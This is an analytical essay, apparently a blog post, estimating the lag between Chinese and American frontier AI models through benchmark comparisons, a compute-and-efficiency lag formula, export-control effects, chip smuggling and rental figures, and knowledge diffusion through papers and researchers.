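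That conclusion depends on which model comes first in the third era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, although users preferred Opus, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Counting from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. Their method also measures the lag on one fixed capability per era rather than the running gap, so it ignores how far past the first model a follower gets. In the first era, they count Llama 3.1-405B as the model that matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, in July 2024, roughly 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. But on the ECI, Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model of the day.

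### One model, several lags

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted a new round of claims that China had caught up. It came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, behind Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 7 days older. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months by comparing K3 with the models just above and below it, and 2.9 months using trend lines.

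Tests of agents and of short programming problems make up 58% of that index's weight. The blogger considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability, and so wanted an ECI score for Kimi K3. Epoch AI hadn't published one yet, so the blogger estimated it by converting the model's score on the first index, which correlates closely with the ECI, and got 158.3.

The first independent results then showed Kimi K3 still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The blogger recalculated Kimi K3's score from the published benchmarks, including some that Moonshot had reported itself, and got 155.5, which is between the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. Measured back from 16 July, those dates give a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the trend lines give 6.1 months.

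Correcting Kimi K3's score from 158.3 to 155.5 lengthens the estimated ECI lag from under three months to five. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, 158.3 is about the level of GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old when Kimi K3 appeared. The blogger's 90% confidence interval for the corrected score is 153.9 to 158.2. The bottom is about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top is again about the level of GPT-5.5, so the lag could be anything from under three months to about seven.

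The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse at hacking than the best recent ones. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with Froman (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations summarised that assessment as a lag of about six months. Kimi K3 led all other models at designing web pages, so it had no lag on that skill. It also beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests for agents, but they say they still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

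### Private tests and unreleased models

Developers may train on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from their training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, tries to measure how much this matters by comparing the lag between closed and open models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model passing it, usually measured at scores five percentage points apart. The recent lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

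Some of that difference may not be real. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, to keep them secret, and instead test copies of the models run by other companies, which sometimes work slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could have raised its scores and made open models look further behind. Many benchmarks lack results for some of the relevant models, so the analysts, with help from Claude Opus 4.7, had to judge which results to accept. But CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show a similar pattern on different tests, so the private benchmarks are probably more accurate. The analysts suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, because the big closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

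Measuring the lag from release dates is also a problem because developers may hold back finished models. In July, scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 looked so close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models they had finished. But OpenAI also held back GPT-4, which it released 218 days after training ended, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Chinese developers took about 14 months to pass GPT-4 measured from its release, and about 21 months measured from the end of training. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5 after 114 days. Measuring from the end of training would therefore lengthen both the old lags and the recent ones, and in these two cases it would add more to the old one. Followers also take time to release a finished model, which would reduce the correction.

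Scores say little about cost, either. In scaling01's view, Kimi K3 needs more computation to reach an answer than its American rivals.

### Shrinking, constant or widening

The lag in general capability shrank a lot between 2023 and January 2025. Since then it has probably stayed about the same or grown a little. Hacking is the main field in which researchers have measured the lag shrinking further.

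Several sources support an early decline in the lag. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, but DeepSeek's R1 matched some of o1-preview's results after only about four months, in January 2025. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap between open and closed models also narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. In *How far behind are open models?*, the gap is smallest around the release of R1 and grows afterwards, on both public and private benchmarks. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the growth is less likely to come from a few odd tests.

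Other series are closer to flat. The rise in Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag from about three months to four doesn't show that the lag widened, because four months is well within the earlier confidence interval and the method changed between the two estimates. CAISI says American models have tended to lead by roughly eight months. McGuire thinks China is managing to stay 6 to 8 months behind, though he expects the American lead to grow over the following year.

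The choice of index can reverse the trend. scaling01's trend lines for the US and China cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, with China moving ahead, but never cross on the ECI. The blogger also found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, and thinks one reason may be that the index's tests are well known and easy to train for.

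In hacking, the lag did shrink from 2025 to 2026 on UK AISI's own tests, but the institute warns that this may not continue. The open models it tested matched closed ones from February 2026 or earlier, and two months later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had ever seen. If followers take longer to match those two, the lag will grow by a month every month until they do, and a test in the summer of 2026 was too early to detect that. The lag of 6 to 7 months that Epoch AI reported in October would fit such a slowdown, but Epoch used different tests, so comparing its figure with UK AISI's doesn't show a trend.

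Towards the end of 2026, some reports said the lag could reach nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* starts from an estimate of three to six months, published in September by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It says the gap would grow to about nine months if American defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further, but gives no calculation. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A few months earlier, Kimi K3 had ranked third on the index.

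Part of that change is due to benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had added to its index, on which Chinese models do slightly worse. If scaling01 was right about unreleased models, part of the American lead also already existed in July and only became visible later. The November limits on rented compute can't explain much of the change, since developers had trained these models before the rule took effect. ChinaTalk still put China 6 to 7 months behind in December. On private benchmarks, open models were already 8 to 10 months behind earlier in the year, so a nine-month lag would show growth only if the same tests had previously shown a shorter one.

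## How quickly a known capability becomes affordable

Chinese developers work with far less compute than American ones and still catch up within months. One reason is that the compute needed for a given capability falls after someone first reaches it. A follower can wait until the compute it has, or will soon have, is enough, rather than matching what the leader used.

### Who can afford a capability, and who gets there first

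Pilz and colleagues write the two steps from money to capability as functions, f_h for hardware prices and f_a for algorithms. A developer that invests an amount of money i then gets performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Rising efficiency has two effects. The first, which the paper calls the access effect, is that reaching a given performance takes less money each year, so more developers can afford it. The second, the performance effect, is that the same money buys better performance each year, so the biggest spender also moves ahead. Suppose a capability costs $900 million this year and overall efficiency triples annually. In two years, a company with $100 million can afford it, but a company that still spends $900 million will get performance that would cost $8.1 billion today.

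Image recognition shows how large the access effect can be. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop. The compute needed for this task halved every nine months, and the compute a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these trends give a 160-fold drop over four years, which accounts for most of the fall in cost.

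Because of the performance effect, Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to be the first to reach dangerous capabilities, such as designing bioweapons or evading human control. Governments can therefore address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing a few large developers. Pilz and colleagues want those developers to test their models thoroughly and report the results to governments, so that everyone else has some warning.

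This only works if the leader notices the new capability. Performance improves gradually, but a new capability can appear abruptly, and a developer that doesn't test for it may release a model without knowing what it can do. A small developer could also reach a capability first through a new method that needs little compute. That seems less likely, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute, developed the modern form of language models and the first reasoning models.

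### A formula for the lag

Let R be the compute ratio on the day the leader reaches some capability. Let E be the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, so that the capability needs 1/E as much compute a year later. Let B be the yearly growth in each side's compute.

If the capability takes all the compute the leader has, the follower starts with 1/R of what it needs. A year later, the follower has B times as much compute and needs E times less, so its share has grown E × B times. After t years the share is (E × B)^t / R. The follower catches up when this equals 1, which gives

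lag in years = ln R / (ln E + ln B)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 16 and, purely for illustration, E = B = 3, the follower has a sixteenth of what it needs at the start, nine sixteenths after a year and all of it after about 15 months.

If a restriction halves the follower's compute, R rises to 32 and the lag to about 19 months, an increase of 3.8 months. Making up a factor of two takes that long at this pace, whether R started at 4 or 400. The increase is also the same for a capability that the leader reaches five years from now, because both sides will have kept growing at the same rate since the cut. If efficiency grows faster, with E = 6, the original lag is 11.5 months and halving the follower's compute adds only 2.9 months.

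A single cut in compute therefore lengthens the lag once, by a fixed number of months. To keep lengthening it, a restriction has to keep raising R, which means slowing the growth of the follower's compute supply. Suppose the leader's compute still triples every year but the follower's only doubles. B in the formula is then the follower's growth factor, 2, and the lag starts at 18.6 months instead of 15. R also grows by half every year, so the lag gets 2.7 months longer for each year that passes before the leader reaches the capability.

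The formula also covers much smaller followers, such as an individual with a fixed budget and a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute. The individual's compute grows only as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year at the rate Pilz and colleagues report. The individual could afford to train a model with the same capability after more than six years if E = 3, or a little over four if E = 6.

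Several of the assumptions behind this are unrealistic. Efficiency doesn't grow equally for both sides. Leaders keep some methods secret, and according to Epoch AI some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which favours the leader, although followers benefit from being able to copy. E also depends on R, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments to find better algorithms.

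Progress is also uneven. Even a follower that knew exactly what to do on the day of the leader's release would have to train a model, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. Total compute also differs from training compute, because companies use much of theirs to run experiments and serve customers. A follower with few customers can put a larger share into its next model, so R may be smaller for training compute than for total compute.

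### When several followers are trying

A restriction usually applies to several followers at once, and for a dangerous capability the first to succeed often matters most. Suppose N followers each have the same constant chance of succeeding in any month, independently of one another. On average, the first success then takes 1/N as long as any particular follower would take. If six followers each need 24 months on average, the first succeeds after 4 months on average.

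If a restriction doubles the wait for all six, the average time until the first arrival rises from 4 months to 8. If it stops one of the six completely and doesn't affect the others, the average rises only to 4.8 months, so even a perfect restriction can add little delay if it misses most of the followers.

Real followers aren't independent, because Chinese developers read the same papers and draw on the same limited supply of chips. They tend to succeed or get stuck together, so six of them shorten the wait for the first success less than six independent developers would. The chance of success also varies over time, since no one can train a rival model in the first few weeks. With 24 followers, the formula gives a first arrival after one month, which is impossible if training alone takes three months.

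The followers' chip supplies also differ widely. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are much more exposed to the November rule. How soon the first follower catches up depends mostly on the best-supplied company that can use its chips well, so delays at the smaller companies could overstate how much lead time the rule provides.

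### How fast efficiency grows

Estimates of E vary widely, even within a single field. Pilz and colleagues cite one study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years, or by a factor of 1.7 each year. The later analysis that found a halving every nine months implies a factor of 2.5 each year.

*Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), of MIT and Epoch AI, that the compute language models needed to reach a set level of performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year, or roughly 3. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the factor at about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety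 organisation, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year for "catch-up" progress.

These figures measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, which depends mainly on pretraining. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from the results. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, reinforcement learning takes up more than half of American developers' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. An estimate that ends in 2023 misses any compute savings from improvements in reinforcement learning since then. The range of 1 to 50 is wide partly because few developers publish how much compute they use.

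Catch-up progress compares the first model to reach some score with a later model that matches it using less training compute. It tends to be faster because the first model is rarely efficient. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively guesses that o1, OpenAI's reasoning model released only a few months earlier, took ten times as many. OpenAI was working out how to build such a model at all, whereas DeepSeek had some idea of what it was aiming for, so the gap doesn't show that efficiency was growing a thousandfold a year.

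The Chinese company 01.AI says its model Yi-Lightning cost $3 million to train, about a thirtieth of the estimated cost of GPT-4 a year and a half earlier, or roughly a tenfold reduction per year. But that reduction reflects cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Hampton also warns that the claim that Yi-Lightning is competitive rests on a single ranking by users.

Followers can also train on the leader's outputs and aim at tests that are already public, and both make catch-up look faster. Putting the catch-up rates into the formula with R = 16 and B = 3 gives a lag of 6.4 to 8.6 months, close to the lag researchers have measured. These rates already include much of what followers gain from copying, so the match doesn't show that ordinary efficiency gains explain the short lag. Estimating how much copying contributes requires starting from a lower E that leaves it out.

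### The cost of using a model

Someone who only wants to use a capability can take an open-weight model and pay only for the chips to run it, not for training. Their lag is the time until a developer releases the weights of a model with that capability, plus any further wait until they can afford to run it.

That second wait can be long. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit for counting compute, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 35 of them. This is easy for a company or a government, but not for someone with a gaming computer.

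Smaller models make capabilities affordable sooner, though more so for some skills than for others. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. According to Epoch AI, it scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for the full R1. On GPQA, the difficult science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for the full model. Individuals may therefore have access to a narrow skill long before a broad one.

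Prices are a poor guide to E. A company may lower its price because it has found a more efficient method, or because it wants to win customers from a rival. The price per word also leaves out how many words a model needs. If the price per word falls to a tenth but a newer model writes twenty times as many words to solve a problem, the task costs twice as much.

### How much more compute the United States has

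The ratio of 16 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the same study, describes the ratio as one of training compute. The distinction matters because serving customers also takes compute, and American companies have more customers.

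Comparisons of whole countries give a lower number. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of just over 5. The AI Futures Project also puts the ratio at about 5. It says Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these figures mean that American companies' spending that year bought 6.4 times as much compute. If E = B = 3, the higher price alone would add about two and a half months of lag.

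Individual companies can be further apart. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

Other ratios compare what each country gains in a year, not what it already has. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. In Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), Georgia Adamson of IFP says the United States would have obtained 31 times as much processing capacity as China if it had banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody had smuggled any. When the yearly ratio is higher than the existing one, R rises as new chips outnumber old ones.

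With B = 3, these ratios give the following lags:

| Comparison | Source | Ratio | Lag with E = 3 | Lag with E = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National shares of high-end compute, 2025 | Just Security | 5.3 | 9.1 months | 6.9 months |
| Anthropic's spending and that of MiniMax and Zhipu, 2025 | Epoch AI | 10 | 12.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Leading developers, 2026 | ChinaTalk | 16 | 15.1 months | 11.5 months |
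| New capacity in 2026 without exports or smuggling | Expansión | 31 | 18.8 months | 14.3 months |
| Production of computing power | 80,000 Hours | 50 | 21.4 months | 16.2 months |

The highest ratio is more than nine times the lowest, but its lag is less than two and a half times as long. Getting R wrong by a factor of two changes the estimated lag by only three or four months.

### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

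IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that IFP derived this from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ChinaTalk reports that IFP used how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. In outline, the method is to estimate how many index points 16 times as much compute is worth, then divide by the number of points the leader gains each year.

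If the leader gains 14.3 points a year, it gains 15.5 points in 13 months. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling is worth just under 4 points.

The lag formula offers another check on the 13-month figure. With R = 16, a lag of 13 months requires E × B to be about 13. According to ServerNews, IFP expects China's total supply to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in late 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, so B for China is about 1.9. E must then be about 7, which is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of 6. So 13 months is reasonable but imprecise. With the same growth in China's compute, an E of 3 would give 19 months and an E of 16 just under 10.

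The measured lag is about half of IFP's 13 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation. 80,000 Hours compares this effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which agrees with the formula, since cutting R from 16 to 4 halves the lag.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nearly half of China's compute comes from channels that American officials want to close. The first Hindustan Times article cites IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips another fifth. According to ServerNews, American-designed chips, including those China buys legally, will still make up about 65% of China's compute in 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming graphics cards that fall just within the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours.

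Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 in 2024. IFP assumed 276,000 for 2026, which Expansión puts at 4% of planned American production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute China had.

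Trade records give some idea of the scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Enforcement seems to have some effect. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But buyers may have found other routes.

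Renting chips abroad has been easier. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which the engineers carried by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The team had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, because it would be hard to change much after leaving.

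Renting advanced chips located abroad appeared to be legal for Chinese companies. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't say whether the ban covered chips that stayed abroad and only did computing for a Chinese customer. In its November 2026 rule, BIS says that the ban had always covered renting. This will probably surprise many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

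The new rule's licensing threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" per Chinese customer, which ChinaTalk converts to about 760 H100s. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked data centres count as one, and if a data centre won't answer a supplier's questions about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

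A limit of 760 H100s is far too low for training a leading model in 2026, but it leaves enough computing power to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was among the best in the world in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which 760 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could carry out in about five months. The limit also becomes looser as algorithms improve. With E = 3, a company could do as much with 760 H100s a year from now as with 2,280 today.

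ChinaTalk estimates that the rule delays China by six months, but that is the delay in compute. The formula gives a shorter delay in capabilities. Losing all rented chips, about a third of the compute that China can use for its most advanced models, would multiply R by 1.5. If China's compute grows 1.9 times a year, replacing the lost compute would take about seven and a half months. But algorithms would improve in the meantime, so Chinese developers would reach a given capability only about two months later if E is 6, or three months later if E is 3.

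The rule might add more lead time than this in later years, because it would also slow the growth of China's compute supply. IFP had expected the compute China rents to rise from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If China lost all of it and replaced none, R would be about 28% higher in 2026 than without the rule, and about 47% higher at the end of 2027.

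In practice, China is unlikely to lose all of it. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. A consultant quoted in the first Hindustan Times article expects middlemen to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Nvidia H200 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong could also ease the shortage.

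The Council on Foreign Relations is much more optimistic about controls, and argues that fully cutting off American chips, models and chipmaking tools would give the United States a lead "measured in years, not months". With E = B = 3, a two-year lag requires an R of 81, higher than any ratio in the table. If China's compute stopped growing, an R of 9 would be enough. A two-year lead is therefore plausible only if the controls hold down the growth of China's compute for years, which depends largely on how many chips China can make itself.

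## What followers learn from proof, papers and people

The lag formula gives the leader and the follower the same yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. For that to hold, followers have to find improvements as fast as the leader does or learn about the leader's. Most can't run nearly as many experiments, so they must learn a good deal from others. They learn some of it from the leader's models, which they can query and train on, but much of it from rivals' successes, published papers and experienced staff.

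### Knowing that it works

Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $500 million if it worked. With a 10% chance of success, its expected value is $50 million, so a careful company won't fund it. If a rival then succeeds, the company might raise its estimate of its own chance to 60%. The expected value rises to $300 million, and the company moves money and staff to the project, although its researchers are no better than before. The company saves even more if it knows which approach worked. A developer with five equally promising approaches, only one of which works, has to try three on average to find it, while a follower who knows which one works only has to pay for that one.

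This seems to be how GPT-3 spread to OpenAI's strongest competitors. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traces how nine models of this type came about. Google and its London laboratory, DeepMind, already had the engineers, data and compute, but in Cottier's view they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work on GPT-3 and on scaling, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to make the discovery, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. Not publishing might therefore have nearly doubled DeepMind's seven-month lag.

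Someone else's success can decide what business a young company goes into. The newsletter AI Under Heaven cites an unnamed source saying that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models.

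Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister did it in 1954. His main example is o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced it in September 2024, and several other developers had their own reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement, which he finds believable. These lags would be longer if measured from when OpenAI first had a working model, which was probably some time before the announcement.

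R1 may have taken a tenth as much compute as o1, but the figure for o1 is a guess. It assumes that OpenAI started from its existing model GPT-4o and that the extra training for reasoning took little compute. If that training took a lot of compute, DeepSeek saved more. It's also unclear how much DeepSeek saved by knowing that reasoning models work. In early 2024, months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had described GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, so it already had part of what it needed.

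AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner case. This DeepMind program, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, did extremely well in the 2020 competition CASP14, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small team of academics published RoseTTAFold, built in about seven months. They knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design, such as its use of attention, a standard component of language models. They didn't know the exact architecture, which errors the training penalised or how DeepMind had made the training work. DeepMind hadn't released the program, so they couldn't train on its predictions in bulk.

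On the competition's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Ho read both figures off a chart. He also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, though this depends on an assumption about how fast the team's chips ran. Knowing that AlphaFold 2 worked, and roughly how, was thus enough for a small team to get close to its accuracy but not match it.

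Letting others go first especially appeals to a company with few chips, because it has little compute to spare for failures. AI Under Heaven describes Chinese equivalents regularly arriving four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches something new. The drawback is that a company that lets others go first only works on what they have already done. Liang said in July 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower".

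### What papers save

GPT-3 spread much more slowly outside the leading laboratories. The first successful deliberate copy was OPT-175B, which Meta released to researchers on request in May 2022, almost two years (23 months) after the GPT-3 paper. Its accuracy was about 2% worse than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

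Cottier names two main causes of the delay. The bigger one was the cost of compute, and the other was the difficulty of finding people with the right skills. Methods were not a serious obstacle, because developers had published most of them, and data cost far less than compute. Three things helped followers most: publicity about what GPT-3 could do, sponsors who paid for compute, and free software for training large models. He gives these rough estimates for the original and the copy:

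| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run cost Meta a seventh of what it cost OpenAI, but most of that difference could be due to hardware. Meta used a newer Nvidia chip, which can be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI used.

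Cottier also estimates how much individual details help a follower. EleutherAI copied its training settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own, which he thinks saved it about a month. In general, he estimates that publishing all the settings saves a follower 8% of the total compute. By the lag formula, that saves about two weeks if efficiency and compute each triple every year. Nobody had published suitable training code, and having to write it delayed EleutherAI by around two months and Meta, which had more staff and money, by about two weeks. The lack of a public dataset delayed EleutherAI by another month.

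A good idea can be worth much more than any of these details. In 2022, DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimates that applying this finding cuts the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of about three. By the same formula, it would save six months for a follower who wouldn't otherwise have known it. Cottier thinks developers should protect their work in roughly this order of value, with insights about algorithms first and training code last.

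Publishing late also helps developers keep a lead. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for about nine, partly to delay wide access to such models. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed followers significantly, but doesn't estimate by how much.

He also gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would publish less about their language models. They had commercial secrets to protect and reason to worry about misuse and about attracting regulators. The forecast looks good so far, given OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 in 2023.

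Meanwhile, followers publish a lot. DeepSeek has described its main models in seven papers, the latest on V4 in April 2026. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion article in a student publication, reports that American papers at ICLR, a leading AI conference, outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, and that the numbers were almost equal in 2025. A researcher at a leading company told the Review that many of the most exciting papers on training models with human feedback came from China. Conference papers don't explain how to build a flagship model, and most come from universities. But American companies can read everything DeepSeek publishes about saving memory or compute while keeping their own methods private, so papers may now help the leaders more than the followers.

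### What people carry

Papers leave out a lot that engineers need to know. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, observed that much engineering know-how is too specialised for anyone to publish. Engineers have to work it out or ask other specialists, and those most likely to know often work for a competitor.

Training a large model takes a lot of this tacit knowledge. For example, a model's error can jump during a run on thousands of chips. An engineer who has seen this before may know whether to wait, slow the training down or go back to an earlier saved copy. One who has only read about it has to experiment, and every wrong guess wastes expensive time on the cluster.

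Cottier estimates that in 2022, a developer with a total compute budget of about $2 million could have reproduced GPT-3 only with skills and hardware that the best three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have afforded more failures and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. On these estimates, skill and good hardware together made up for a fivefold difference in budget, or almost nine months in the lag formula.

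DeepSeek's example suggests that followers don't have to get this experience from American companies. If they did, restrictions on hiring might delay them a lot. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers and found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year. The American institutions were mostly universities, where nobody was training models on the scale of GPT-4.

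The same researchers' 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors. The share with careers only in China was 53.5%, barely changed from a year earlier. Eighty authors had an American affiliation, and they were the most cited group. About 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there.

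Zegart and Johnston see the returning researchers as a transfer of American knowledge to China, but their data may exaggerate it. They traced careers through a database of academic publications, and their list of DeepSeek authors' current American employers includes a children's hospital and a drug company. Some of the people at these employers probably just share a name with a DeepSeek author. If so, the true share of DeepSeek's staff with American experience is even lower. The database also can't show what anyone learned privately from a friend at another company.

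More senior people have begun to move from American companies to Chinese ones. An article by the Korean journalist 이, *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*, cites a Financial Times report in which three recruiters said they had helped about 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google and worked on its Gemini models, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run basic research in its AI division. Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI on models that operate a computer, left to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. Tencent put him in charge of all its foundation models in July 2026, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*. Someone in such a position can stop a company from wasting months on an approach they have already seen fail.

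But few researchers have moved to China. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, only 10 had moved to China and 87 were still at American institutions, according to Emarat Al Youm's *واشنطن تخشى خسارة سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام بكين بسبب هجرة الكفاءات* (2026). The recruiters' figures suggest that moves have become more common since then, though recruiters handle only some of them.

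China has gained far more from people who trained there and stayed. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The figures come from Carnegie China, the same institute's China centre, which looked at 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, another leading conference. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report on the same study, attributes about half of China's increase to each of two changes. Researchers with a first degree from China grew from 46% of the sample to 57%, and the share of them working in China grew from 57% to 69%. Thirty moves a year are less than 1% of the roughly 3,500 people in the sample who work in the United States.

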